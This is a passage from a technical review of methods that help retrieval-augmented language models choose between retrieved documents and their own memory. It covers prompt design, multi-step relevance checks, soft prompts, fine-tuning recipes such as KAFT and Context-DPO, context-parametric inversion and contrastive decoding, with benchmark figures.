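This is a single-author study, and its account of earlier work needs checking. It contrasts a 47% rate of ignoring the document in Longpre and colleagues' experiments with a 96% rate of accepting it in those of Xie and colleagues. The 96% fits ChatGPT but not PaLM 2, which answered from memory in 15.8% of cases, and Longpre and colleagues' results varied too much with the training data for one figure to represent them. The study also credits "Augenstein et al." with the finding that models rely on memory when given evidence on both sides, which it says contradicts Xie and colleagues. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting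 Contexts* (2024) describes that finding in a way that matches an experiment by Xie and colleagues themselves.

The discussion of safety also mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for famous facts. In the study's results, 94.6% is the rate for obscure facts, and the rate for famous ones is 71.0%.

### Writing the instruction

According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide, text in a request's "instructions" field takes priority over the prompt in the "input" field. A rule about sources therefore belongs in the instructions, and the retrieved documents belong in the input, where any commands they contain have lower priority.

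OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts than older models needed. It advises developers to state the constraints, the available evidence and what the answer should contain, rather than copy over every instruction from an old prompt. For uncertain cases, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests telling the model not to invent figures or references, and to prefer phrases such as "Based on the provided context". Such a phrase indicates where an answer came from, but does not by itself stop the model from adding things from memory.

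The objectives in the previous section's table can be written almost directly as prompts. The contract assistant's prompt could read, "Answer only from the lease below. If the lease does not cover the question, say so. If it covers part of the question, answer only that part." The general assistant's could read, "Use the search results where they answer the question. Otherwise, answer from your own knowledge and say that you did." In Mohammadi's pilot, one added sentence nearly eliminated unsupported claims, which suggests that plain wording like this can be enough to keep a model within the document.

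### Choosing among a dozen prompts

Hagström and colleagues tuned the wording of their prompts. For each CUB dataset, they prepared 11 or 12 prompts in three versions, for models trained only to predict text, instruction-tuned models and models available only through a company's interface. People wrote about half of the prompts, and chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, wrote the rest. For each model, the team kept the prompt with the highest average BCU on the validation items.

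No single prompt was best for every combination of model and dataset. Of the 33 combinations, a prompt written by a person was best in 16, one written by a chatbot in 11, and the default prompt in the other six.

Choosing a prompt by its average score can reduce performance on some types of context. On CounterFact, the winning prompt for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct raised total BCU from 70.1 to 78.0. It raised BCU on conflicting contexts from 25.9 to 98.6 but lowered it on irrelevant ones from 84.5 to 35.3. That prompt would suit an application whose documents are nearly always relevant, but not a general assistant with a weak search engine.

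A prompt chosen for its high score can also do worse than the default on new questions. The one chosen for GPT-4.1 mini on DRUID did worse on all three kinds of context in the test, including gold contexts, where BCU fell from 96.6 to 82.9. On Natural Questions, the total for GPT-4.1 fell from 63.5 to 62.0. The default prompt there already asked for answers "based on the context below", so there was less room for improvement.

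### Soft prompts

A model converts the words of a prompt into vectors before its first layer. A soft prompt is a set of vectors supplied directly to that layer. Training adjusts these vectors until they have the desired effect, and they need not correspond to any text. Soft prompts require access to the model's internals, so they work only with models that a developer can run and modify.

*Conflict-Aware Soft Prompting for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) replaces the retrieved passage with a soft prompt. In its system, CARE, a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter, called the context assessor, reads the question, the passage and 16 extra tokens. Its final internal states at those 16 positions become the soft prompt. The original model, whose parameters stay unchanged, then receives the question and the 16 vectors but not the passage, so the vectors must encode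 both the passage's content and how far to rely on it.

Training has two stages. First, the assessor processes 2 million Wikipedia passages and learns to produce vectors from which the original model can reconstruct the text. Then it learns when a passage deserves trust, using questions from Natural Questions that the model has already tried to answer without context. If the model was wrong, the assessor gets a passage that contains the answer. If the model was right, it gets a passage on the same topic without the correct answer, which may be irrelevant or misleading. The quantity to minimize in this stage is

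L = L_LM + λ Σ_i KL(student_i ‖ teacher_i)

The first term is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The second, weighted by λ, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the student distribution differs from the teacher distribution at each token i of the answer. The student distribution is what the model produces from the 16 vectors. The teacher distribution comes from the same model, given the full passage if the passage is helpful and no passage if it is not. An unhelpful passage should therefore produce vectors that leave the model answering as it would without the passage.

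CARE improved scores modestly. Averaged over six scores on five datasets, Mistral 7B rose from 0.436 with ordinary RAG to 0.458 with CARE, and Llama 3 8B rose from 0.440 to 0.467. The 5% improvement that Choi and colleagues report for Mistral is relative, equivalent to an absolute gain of 0.022. Mistral improved from 0.419 to 0.447 on Natural Questions but did not improve on the fact-checking set FactKG. CARE slightly increased the time per question, from 1.07 to 1.19 seconds.

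When the assessor trained only on unhelpful passages, instead of both helpful and unhelpful ones, the model almost stopped learning from context. Its accuracy on questions it could not answer from memory fell from 29.1% to 7.1%. With only helpful passages, accuracy on questions it could already answer from memory fell from 76.6% to 69.6%. Replacing the unhelpful passages on the same topic with random ones lowered overall accuracy from 43.8% to 41.4%.

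The design has a weakness with facts that have changed. The assessor is trained to discount passages when the model's memory is correct, but it can use only the question, the passage and the model's own knowledge. A model that is confident about Malabo will give the assessor much the same signal before and after the decree, so CARE might discount the news report as well as the forged notice. Choi and colleagues did not test changed facts separately. Their main results use a single short passage per question, and they expect 16 vectors to be too few for longer documents.

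*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes a related method, TCR, which leaves the document in the prompt and puts trained vectors in front of it. These vectors encode three scores: how well the document matches the question in meaning, whether it is factually consistent, and how likely the model is to already know the answer. An engineer can inspect the scores when an answer is wrong, which is hardly possible with CARE's 16 vectors.

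### Splitting the task into checks

A single prompt asks the model to decide whether a document is relevant, read it and answer, all at once. CUB's multi-agent technique gives these jobs to separate calls. The "agents" are the same model with different prompts. Hagström and colleagues used it only with the six instruction-tuned or chat models, because the others do not follow instructions well enough. It works like this:

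1. **Judge relevance.** The model receives the question and the document, and labels the document relevant or irrelevant. The prompt tells it not to use its own knowledge or judge whether the document is accurate. If the label is "irrelevant", a new call asks the question without the document, and that answer is final.

2. **Answer.** If the label is "relevant", the model answers with the document in the prompt.

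3. **Judge faithfulness.** Another call presents the document, the question and the proposed answer, and asks for a brief explanation of whether the answer reflects the document. If it does, the answer is final.

4. **Refine.** If it does not, the model receives all of this again together with the feedback and two worked examples, and writes a new answer.

Each question takes two to four calls instead of one, which adds cost and delay. The model should label the report on the 2026 decree relevant. If it then answers Malabo, the faithfulness check should catch the mismatch, and refinement should change the answer to Ciudad de la Paz. Given the article on fisheries, the model should answer from memory, and that answer is out of date. The forged notice should pass every check and lead the model to answer Bata, because no step in this procedure verifies that a document is true.

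The checks worked as intended on the HPV vaccine item from the previous section. The document did not settle the claim, but the model had answered False. With the separate calls, the final answer was None.

### How well models judge relevance

Everything after the first step depends on the relevance label. On CounterFact, all six models correctly labelled at least 98% of the gold contexts and 99% of the irrelevant ones. The other cases were harder. The table shows the percentage of correct labels:

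| Model | CounterFact, conflicting | NQ, gold | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 24.3 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 26.3 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 10.7 | 80.7 | 76.1 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 19.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 25.8 | 76.3 |
| Command A | 99.9 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.6 | 94.3 | 79.7 | 43.5 | 77.1 |
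| GPT-4.1 | 82.1 | 95.2 | 83.1 | 47.5 | 75.0 |

Models score low on conflicting CounterFact sentences because they often classify a sentence as irrelevant when it contradicts their parametric memory. Given the report on the decree, a model would reason that the capital is Malabo, not Ciudad de la Paz, so the document has nothing to do with the question. It would then answer from memory and discard the one document that could have corrected it. Models made this error even when prompted to ignore their own knowledge. They made it less often with the longer passages of NQ and DRUID, perhaps because more detail makes a passage look relevant regardless of what it claims.

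On NQ, the models mainly err the other way. Most accepted more than half of the irrelevant paragraphs, which come from the same Wikipedia page as the answer. Overall accuracy was 70–75%, only a little above the roughly 67% that labelling every document relevant would score. Some of the apparent errors may be correct judgements, though, because up to 14% of the paragraphs labelled irrelevant may contain the answer or a hint.

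The larger Qwen model was not better at judging relevance here. The 7-billion-parameter version caught more than twice as many irrelevant paragraphs as the 32-billion-parameter version, but it also rejected 19% of the gold paragraphs, while the larger version rejected 5%. Both error rates matter to a developer, because a model can do well on irrelevant documents simply by rejecting more of everything.

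### From the judge's accuracy to the final score

A short calculation shows how the relevance label affects the result. Let s be the share of irrelevant documents that the judge catches, and r the model's usual BCU on irrelevant documents, as a fraction. When the judge catches a document, the model answers without it and gives its memory answer, which scores 1. Suppose that it otherwise performs as usual. The expected score is then

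s + (1 − s) · r

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct catches 59.35% of the irrelevant NQ paragraphs, and it usually scores 31.0 on such paragraphs. If it scored 100 on the ones it catches and 31.0 on the rest, its overall score would be 0.5935 + 0.4065 × 0.310 = 0.7195, or about 72. The observed score was 73.3, so the relevance judge accounts for nearly all the improvement.

The same calculation comes within about 3 points of the observed score for four of the other five models. For Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, it gives 58.3, but the observed score is 49.2. Either its judge mostly caught paragraphs that would not have misled the model anyway, or the later steps spoiled some good answers.

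The drop in score from wrong rejections can be estimated in much the same way. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct accepts 76.1% of the conflicting NQ passages and normally follows 65.0% of them. If every rejected passage leads to a memory answer, which scores 0 here, the expected score is 0.761 × 65.0, or about 49.5. The observed score was 52.2. The loss was smaller on gold passages, where BCU fell from 76.2 to 66.1, because the model sometimes answers correctly from memory after a wrong rejection.

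Whether the checks are worthwhile therefore depends on how many retrieved pages are irrelevant. For this model, they add 42.3 points on irrelevant pages and subtract 10.1 points on gold ones. If w is the share of irrelevant pages and the rest are gold, the gains and losses balance when 42.3w = 10.1(1 − w), so w = 0.19. The separate calls improve the average score if more than about a fifth of the pages are irrelevant. Otherwise, the plain prompt scores higher and costs less.

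This assumes that answering from memory is the right response to an irrelevant page. A contract assistant can use the same judge, but it should reply "The document does not cover this" instead of prompting the model again without the document. If the judge mistakes contradiction for irrelevance, an unusual notice period in a lease would lead the assistant to tell the tenant that the lease has none.

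### When the later checks do harm

The faithfulness check and the refinement step can also make answers worse. Command A, a model that Cohere built for RAG, correctly labelled 99.9% of the conflicting CounterFact sentences as relevant, and with the plain prompt it followed all of them. With the separate calls, it followed only 39.1%. The relevance judge cannot have caused this drop, so either the faithfulness judge rejected answers that matched the context, or refinement replaced good answers. In 32.2% of cases, the final answer was the true answer, which was not in the context.

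Prompt wording may have contributed. The faithfulness prompt instructs the model to disregard its own knowledge, but the refinement prompt for NQ allows it to keep an answer "if it is correct", which may lead it to rely on its memory again. If the CounterFact version has similar wording, that could explain part of the result. Hagström and colleagues published accuracies for the relevance judge but not for the faithfulness judge, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

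Developers of such a procedure should save the output of every step so that they can tell, for each wrong final answer, whether the model rejected a useful document, misread it, or gave the right answer and then changed it. It is also worth running the procedure once without the faithfulness check and refinement, because the relevance judge alone provides most of the benefit on irrelevant pages.

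## Fine-tuning on mixed contexts

Prompting requires an instruction with every question, and its effect varies with the wording. Fine-tuning trains the model to choose between context and memory, so an ordinary prompt is enough afterwards. It requires suitable training data and a model whose parameters the developer can change, and almost all of its cost comes before the model is used.

The version that Hagström and colleagues tested in CUB follows a recipe that Li, Rawat and colleagues proposed in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022). They called it knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT. It trains a model to rely on relevant context first, to fall back on memory when there is none, and to ignore irrelevant context. Let M be the original model and M′ the fine-tuned one. For a question q with a context c, training aims for

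M′(c + q) = a, if c is relevant and supports the answer a

M′(c + q) = M(q), if c is irrelevant or empty

The model does not receive the relevance label as input, so it has to learn to judge relevance from the text. One of Li and colleagues' questions asks in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. The four kinds of training example look like this:

| Context | What it contains | Target answer |
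|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A passage that says they met in Hungary | Hungary (from context) |
| Counterfactual | The same passage with Russia in place of Hungary | Russia (from context) |
| Irrelevant | A passage that does not answer the question | The original model's own answer (irrelevant context) |
| Empty | Nothing | The original model's own answer (empty context) |

The words in brackets are part of the target, so the model also reports how it classified the context.

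Li and colleagues obtained the memory answers by asking the original model every question without a document. The prompt included worked examples of when to answer "I don't know". For the counterfactual passages, a T5 model generated plausible false answers, and a program substituted them for every mention of the true answer. They took some irrelevant passages at random from other questions. Harder ones discussed the right topic without giving the answer, and many of these came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which people had marked the questions that the passages didn't answer.

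Li and colleagues trained two T5 models and three sizes of Google's PaLM. They tested how often the models followed a false passage, using questions that all five could answer from memory. The largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, gave the passage's answer 24 times as often after KAFT as after ordinary fine-tuning on question-answering data. Given an irrelevant passage, the KAFT model avoided taking its answer from it six times as often as the ordinarily fine-tuned model and 1.6 times as often as the original model. This second measure is lenient because it counts any answer whose words are mostly absent from the passage, even if the model would not have given that answer from memory.

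### What each kind of example teaches

When Li and colleagues reduced or removed the counterfactual examples, the model followed false passages much less. Training on relevant passages alone cannot teach this well, because the model can often answer correctly from memory without using them. When the passage is counterfactual, the answer from memory doesn't match the training target, so the model has to use the passage to lower the training loss. The model did not noticeably memorize the false answers. Without a document, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM gave the false training answer to 0.7% of the questions after training, compared with 0.6% before.

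Removing the irrelevant examples made models less robust. Models trained only on relevant passages had never seen a document that they should ignore, and they extracted answers from irrelevant passages more than any others in the comparison. A year later, *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) also found that fine-tuning with distracting passages made models more robust to them. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because later methods routinely include such passages.

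The memory answer is an unusual training target, because it is sometimes wrong. Most question-answering datasets use the correct answer even when the passage does not contain it. Suppose a training example pairs the article on Equatorial Guinea's fisheries with the answer "Ciudad de la Paz", and the model does not know that answer. Nothing in the input leads to it, so the model can only memorize it, and it learns that documents are a poor guide to the target. Li and colleagues measured this effect without any counterfactual examples in the training data. The figures are the percentages of false TriviaQA passages that each model followed:

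| Training data, without counterfactual examples | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as target even for irrelevant passages | 15 | 37 |
| Memory targets; a passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer's words | 20 | 51 |
| Memory targets; stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33 | 54 |
| The same, with TriviaQA left out of training | 52 | 69 |

Removing TriviaQA from the training data helped even though the test used TriviaQA questions. Its passages come from a search system, and some mention the answer without supporting it. A developer who trains on retrieved documents should therefore check the relevance labels before adding more data.

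Li and colleagues did not test a mixture without empty contexts. The best evidence on what empty contexts contribute comes from *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026), which fine-tuned five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA. The training questions came from exams in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question had eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from its own field and the rest came from the other fields.

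Training with more documents from the right field raised accuracy when the test documents supported the correct answer, but it lowered accuracy without documents and made the models easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer. The drop without documents persisted when the test prompts had the format that the comparison model had seen in training, so an unfamiliar format does not explain it. Training with no documents from the right field resembles the first row of the table above, since the model must give correct answers that its documents do not contain. This training makes a model less faithful to context but better at answering without it.

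Uzunoglu and colleagues explain the loss of memory by the availability of an easier solution. A model can copy a fact from the document and so has less reason to store it. They also prove a modest formal version. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about the task that the parameters must hold for the model to keep its expected error at or below ρ with a context of size k. For any larger context size m,

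I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

The inequality holds because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra text and do what the other model did. It implies that a model can perform adequately while storing less, but not that training will produce such a model. Measurements provide more direct evidence. Training with informative documents shifted the updates from the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer often linked to stored facts, to the attention modules. Examples with empty contexts counteract this shift, because the model can answer them only from memory.

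### The mixture in CUB

Hagström and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, after a warm-up in which the rate rose gradually. Other learning rates made no significant difference on the validation data. They stopped training when the loss on that data no longer improved. The examples came from four datasets in these proportions:

| Dataset | Task | Share of examples | Relevant | Irrelevant | Empty | Counterfactual |
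|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading questions | 40% | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 30% | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| AVeriTeC | Fact-checking | 15% | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| DYNAMICQA | Sentence completion | 15% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The first three datasets make up 85% of the examples and have the same internal proportions, so the overall mixture is

Relevant: 0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.6275, or about 63%

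Irrelevant: 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.22, or 22%

Empty: 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0925, or about 9%

Counterfactual: 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06, or 6%

In a set of 10,000 examples, only 600 would contradict the model's memory. The share was no higher in the original recipe, where the weights Li and colleagues published work out to about 49% relevant, 46% irrelevant or empty, and 5% counterfactual. CUB's version therefore trains considerably less on cases where the model should answer from memory.

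All the counterfactual examples in CUB's mixture are sentence completions, the same format as its CounterFact test. The mixture has no search questions or fact-checks in which the context contradicts the model's memory. This may be why Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's BCU on conflicting contexts rose from 25.9 to 62.3 on CounterFact but fell from 65.0 to 52.7 on Natural Questions, although some of the other models improved on both. A developer who copies the mixture should at least create counterfactual examples in the application's format.

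Hagström and colleagues also changed the memory targets. For irrelevant and empty contexts, they used only questions that the model had answered correctly, whereas Li and colleagues also kept wrong answers and "I don't know" as targets. The change avoids training the model to repeat its mistakes, but it also removes examples of declining to answer.

Two fact-checking items from CUB show that fine-tuning can lead a model to answer False instead of None. With the HPV article, which did not settle the claim, fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5's probability of None from 0.25 to 0.00, and the model answered False with a probability of 0.90. It also answered False when given the passage on Aristotle. BCU counts the Aristotle answer as correct and the HPV answer as wrong, although None was reasonable in both cases.

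The training targets should therefore match the objective. When the context is irrelevant or empty, the memory answer is a suitable target for a general assistant, but a contract assistant needs a refusal. A fact-checker needs examples in which the evidence is related but insufficient and the target is "Not enough evidence", because neither version of the recipe treats that case separately.

### Training on preferred answers

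The method above trains a model only to imitate answers, whereas preference training shows it two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses preference training to make models follow a document that contradicts their memory. Its training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate model to score answers.

The ConFiQA dataset uses facts about popular people, places and works. GPT-4 wrote a true passage around each fact, and a program then replaced the answer with a false one. Some questions require linking up to four facts. For example, one asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen. In the altered passages, Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić leads the United States. The preferred answer uses these statements to reach Komšić, while the rejected answer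 uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

Let x be the prompt with its document, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. If π is the model in training and π₀ the original, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. When training starts, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Imitation raises only the probability of the faithful answer, whereas DPO also penalizes the answer from memory.

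On ConFiQA questions that need a single fact, the models followed the false passage in these percentages of cases. The prompt is the combination of Bob's opinion and an instruction that Zhou and colleagues devised:

| Model | Original | Prompt | Imitation of faithful answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
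| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The training and test questions came from the same generator, which favours the trained models. On Natural Questions passages with swapped names, models trained with Context-DPO scored 88.9–98.4%, but the prompt alone achieved 77.8–87.4%. The difference for Qwen2 was only 5.5 points.

Context-DPO trains models only to be faithful to the context. Its training passages always support an answer, so training never includes wholly irrelevant documents. Bi and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the models' parametric knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral chose the best answer on 52.7% of questions, down from 54.7% before training, while Qwen2's score hardly changed. They acknowledge that they did not test the method extensively in ordinary RAG.

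### Reinforcement learning for and against the context

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and a program scores them. Two recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. If answer i receives the reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each update so the model does not change too abruptly.

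*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to faithfulness in a method called CANOE. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 training questions and passages from Wikidata facts, with no human labelling. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require two to four steps of reasoning, and some contradict well-known facts. Other examples combine passages for up to three questions in random order, so the model has to find the useful one.

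The model writes its reasoning, then a full answer and finally a short one. Its reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

- **Accuracy:** the short answer exactly matches the one that the passage supports.
- **Usefulness of the full answer:** the program replaces the passage with the model's full answer and asks the question again. The score is 1 if the model now gets the short answer right.
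- **Format:** the output has the required parts.

The second score addresses a failure in early experiments, where models trained with only the accuracy reward tended to copy phrases from the passage and lost the ability to write long answers. This score measures faithfulness only indirectly, since a full answer that contains the right name can score 1 even if it also makes several unsupported claims.

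Si and colleagues report that CANOE improved Llama 3 8B's overall score by 22.6% across 11 tasks, including summarization and text simplification. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CANOE also scored higher overall than GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, both now long out of date. CANOE trains some robustness to irrelevant context by including distractors alongside a useful passage. However, every example contains its answer somewhere in the context, so the training doesn't cover the case where no document helps.

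*Knowledgeable-R1* has nearly the opposite aim. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents it as a way to keep correct memory answers when a document is misleading or irrelevant, without losing the benefit of good documents. For each question, training uses three branches:

1. The model answers from the question alone, which exercises its memory.
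2. It answers with the document in the prompt.
3. The program takes the memory answers from the first branch and computes how likely the model would be to write them with the document in the prompt. If they earn a high reward, training raises that probability.

The third branch matters because a model that habitually follows documents would rarely answer from memory when the prompt contains one, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers sampled during training. Rewards depend on whether the answer is correct.

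Suppose the model writes four answers with a misleading document, one of them correct, and four from memory, all correct. Five of the eight answers earn a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484. Each memory answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = 0.77, so training makes it more likely when the document is present. Answers written with the document also receive a second advantage, calculated by comparing them only with each other, which gives good documents extra weight. The paper illustrates the need for this with a country that has changed its capital.

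If the document is right and memory is wrong every time, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each memory answer has an advantage of −1. Training multiplies these negative advantages by a factor between 0.01 and 1, and lowers the factor when documents do much better than memory in the current batch. If this question were the whole batch, the factor would be 0.01 and the penalty would nearly vanish. Without this factor, a training set with mostly good documents would teach the model never to rely on memory.

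The main test again used ConFiQA, but scored it the other way round. Context-DPO counts the passage's false answer as a success, and *Knowledgeable-R1* counts it as an error. On questions with several false statements in the passages, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Correct real-world answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG prompt | 8.1% |
| GRPO trained only on answers with documents | 19.7% |
| Question alone, no document | 25.8% |
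| *Knowledgeable-R1* | 37.3% |

The trained model did better with misleading passages than the untrained model did with none. Resistance to the passages cannot fully explain this, so training must also have improved how the model recalls or combines facts. The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the documents were fully correct. But the trained model has the same weakness as CARE with facts that have changed. If it has only Malabo in its parametric memory, it may reject the news report along with the forged notice.

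### Why ordinary tuning can weaken the use of context

The main objection to fine-tuning for faithfulness is that more training on documents can make a model rely on them less. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B during instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests. They regularly tested the models with contexts that contradicted memory. Llama 2's reliance on the context rose from about 30% to 60% early in training on the TULU dataset, then fell to about 35%. Its average score on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept rising long after this decline began.

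Goyal and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The fall remained when they removed every training example that mentioned countries or capitals and then tested on capitals, so it was not merely the result of the models learning the tested facts. A lack of documents in the training data did not explain it either, because it also occurred when they kept only examples with a context, and when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

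What mattered was whether the model needed the document. To measure this, they computed the perplexity of each target answer without its context. For an answer of T tokens, y_1 to y_T, this is

exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | question, y_1 … y_(t−1)) )

A low value means the model could largely predict the answer from the question alone. Removing the 25% of examples with the lowest values barely reduced reliance on context.

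Their explanation is that different examples drive learning at different stages of training. The model can answer some examples either by reading the context or by remembering, such as a question about the capital of Thailand with Bangkok in the context. Early in training, examples that require reading have the largest errors and dominate the updates, so attention to the context grows. Once the model handles those well, most of the remaining error comes from examples like the Bangkok one, and strengthening the stored link between Thailand and Bangkok reduces it further. Attention then shifts back towards the subject of the question.

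They proved this for a simplified model with one layer and one attention head. Let p_c be the probability of the context's answer and p_a that of the memory answer, and let

C = p_c / (p_c + p_a)

When the context conflicts with parametric memory, C is higher after one training step than before training or after two steps. The proof does not cover large models, but the experiments with filtered data support the same explanation.

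This seems to contradict Uzunoglu and colleagues, whose models came to depend more on documents. The results probably differ because of what the models already knew. Uzunoglu and colleagues' documents helped with hard exam questions, whereas the harmful examples in Goyal and colleagues' data repeated facts that the model could recall. If so, the only relevant documents that teach a model to rely on context are those it needs to answer correctly. Relevant examples make up 63% of CUB's mixture, but many of them may teach the model to rely on memory, because Hagström and colleagues did not select examples in which the model needed the document.

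Goyal and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Removing the low-perplexity examples** largely prevented the fall, but scores on standard tests were lower than with the full dataset.
- **Adding counterfactual passages** equal to 10% of the Alpaca instruction dataset improved faithfulness on altered biographies. It did nothing for instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Adding only 1% to TULU left SQuAD unharmed but had minimal benefit.
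- **Training only the matrices that determine attention weights** helped on passages about invented world events but not on biographies or quotations, and could lower standard scores.

Later work mostly accepted the diagnosis and changed the training data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites the inversion as a reason to add ConFiQA's counterfactual passages to its own training. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, offer another explanation, in which the loss appears with the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the model's. Few examples in the three instruction datasets they studied depended on text from the user, so models may learn to give that text less weight. Their method scores each training example for this dependence and adds an indicator to those above a threshold. Models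 trained this way did better on reading tasks. Unlike filtering, the method also keeps the examples below the threshold.

The inversion probably does not occur in all current models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen3 rely less on memory and Ministral-3 rely on it much more, which suggests that the outcome depends on the training data. But they compared only finished models, so their results cannot show whether reliance on context had been higher midway through training.

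### Failures to test for

A trained preference for context may not transfer to a new kind of question. Si and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B on ConFiQA, on the multiple-choice test FaithEval, and on FollowRAG, which combines four sets of open questions with retrieved documents:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | ConFiQA, exact match | FaithEval, accuracy | FollowRAG, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
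| Original | 49.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.1 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| Context-DPO | 66.3 | 37.5 | 43.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning and Context-DPO both improved results on ConFiQA but worsened them on FaithEval, which also tests faithfulness. Supervised fine-tuning also halved accuracy with retrieved documents, a loss that testing on ConFiQA alone would not have revealed. It nearly matched Context-DPO on ConFiQA, so its negligible effect in Bi and colleagues' experiments is probably due more to how they trained those models than to a general weakness of the method.

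Fine-tuning can also harm general ability. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on tasks that depend on a document. Faithfulness improved, but scores for following instructions dropped by 37.9%. The drop was still considerable among answers of similar length, so shorter answers don't fully explain it. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) tested questions that combine stored facts with a false premise, such as Paris being in another country. It found that simple fine-tuning brought little improvement and could damage factual knowledge.

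Memory targets also go out of date. KAFT needs a separate dataset for every model, because the target for an irrelevant document is what that particular model remembers. Even during training, the model's memory changes while the targets stay fixed. As a possible remedy, Li and colleagues suggested running the current model twice on each irrelevant example and minimizing

L = CE( M′(c + q), M′(q) )

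CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the prediction with the document gives a low probability to the answer produced without it. Training treats M′(q) as fixed, so only the answer with the document changes. The method doubles the forward passes for those examples, and Li and colleagues had not tested it. *Knowledgeable-R1* also generates new answers from memory during training, but still needs an answer key to score them.

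None of these methods helps when the correct answer changes over time. A training set from 2025 would pair the article on fisheries with the answer Malabo, and CUB's filter for correct answers would keep the example because the answer key is equally old. Training on it might even strengthen the outdated answer. It is safer to leave out questions whose answers are likely to change, or to train the model to respond to them by saying that the document does not help.

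CUB's rule for when to stop training is based on validation loss. It could miss an inversion, because a model can keep improving on its training task while relying less and less on context. A developer can catch this by saving the model at regular intervals and testing each version on four small sets of questions: some with conflicting documents, some with irrelevant documents, some with no documents, and some from unrelated tasks. The first checks should come early, because in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, reliance on context often peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once.

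## Contrastive decoding with and without the context

Contrastive decoding changes how the software picks each token of the answer, without changing the model's parameters as fine-tuning does or its input as prompting does. The model runs once with the document in the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two sets of logits is the document's effect, and a formula combines the two sets to enlarge or shrink that effect.

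These methods need logits for the whole vocabulary. Commercial APIs often don't provide them, so developers can usually use these methods only with models they run themselves.

### Amplifying what the context changed

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) to make models follow documents that contradict their memory. Let p₀(y) be the probability of token y given the question alone, and p₁(y) its probability once the context is in the prompt. CAD multiplies p₁ by a power of the ratio between them:

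p_CAD(y) ∝ p₁(y) · [p₁(y) / p₀(y)]^α

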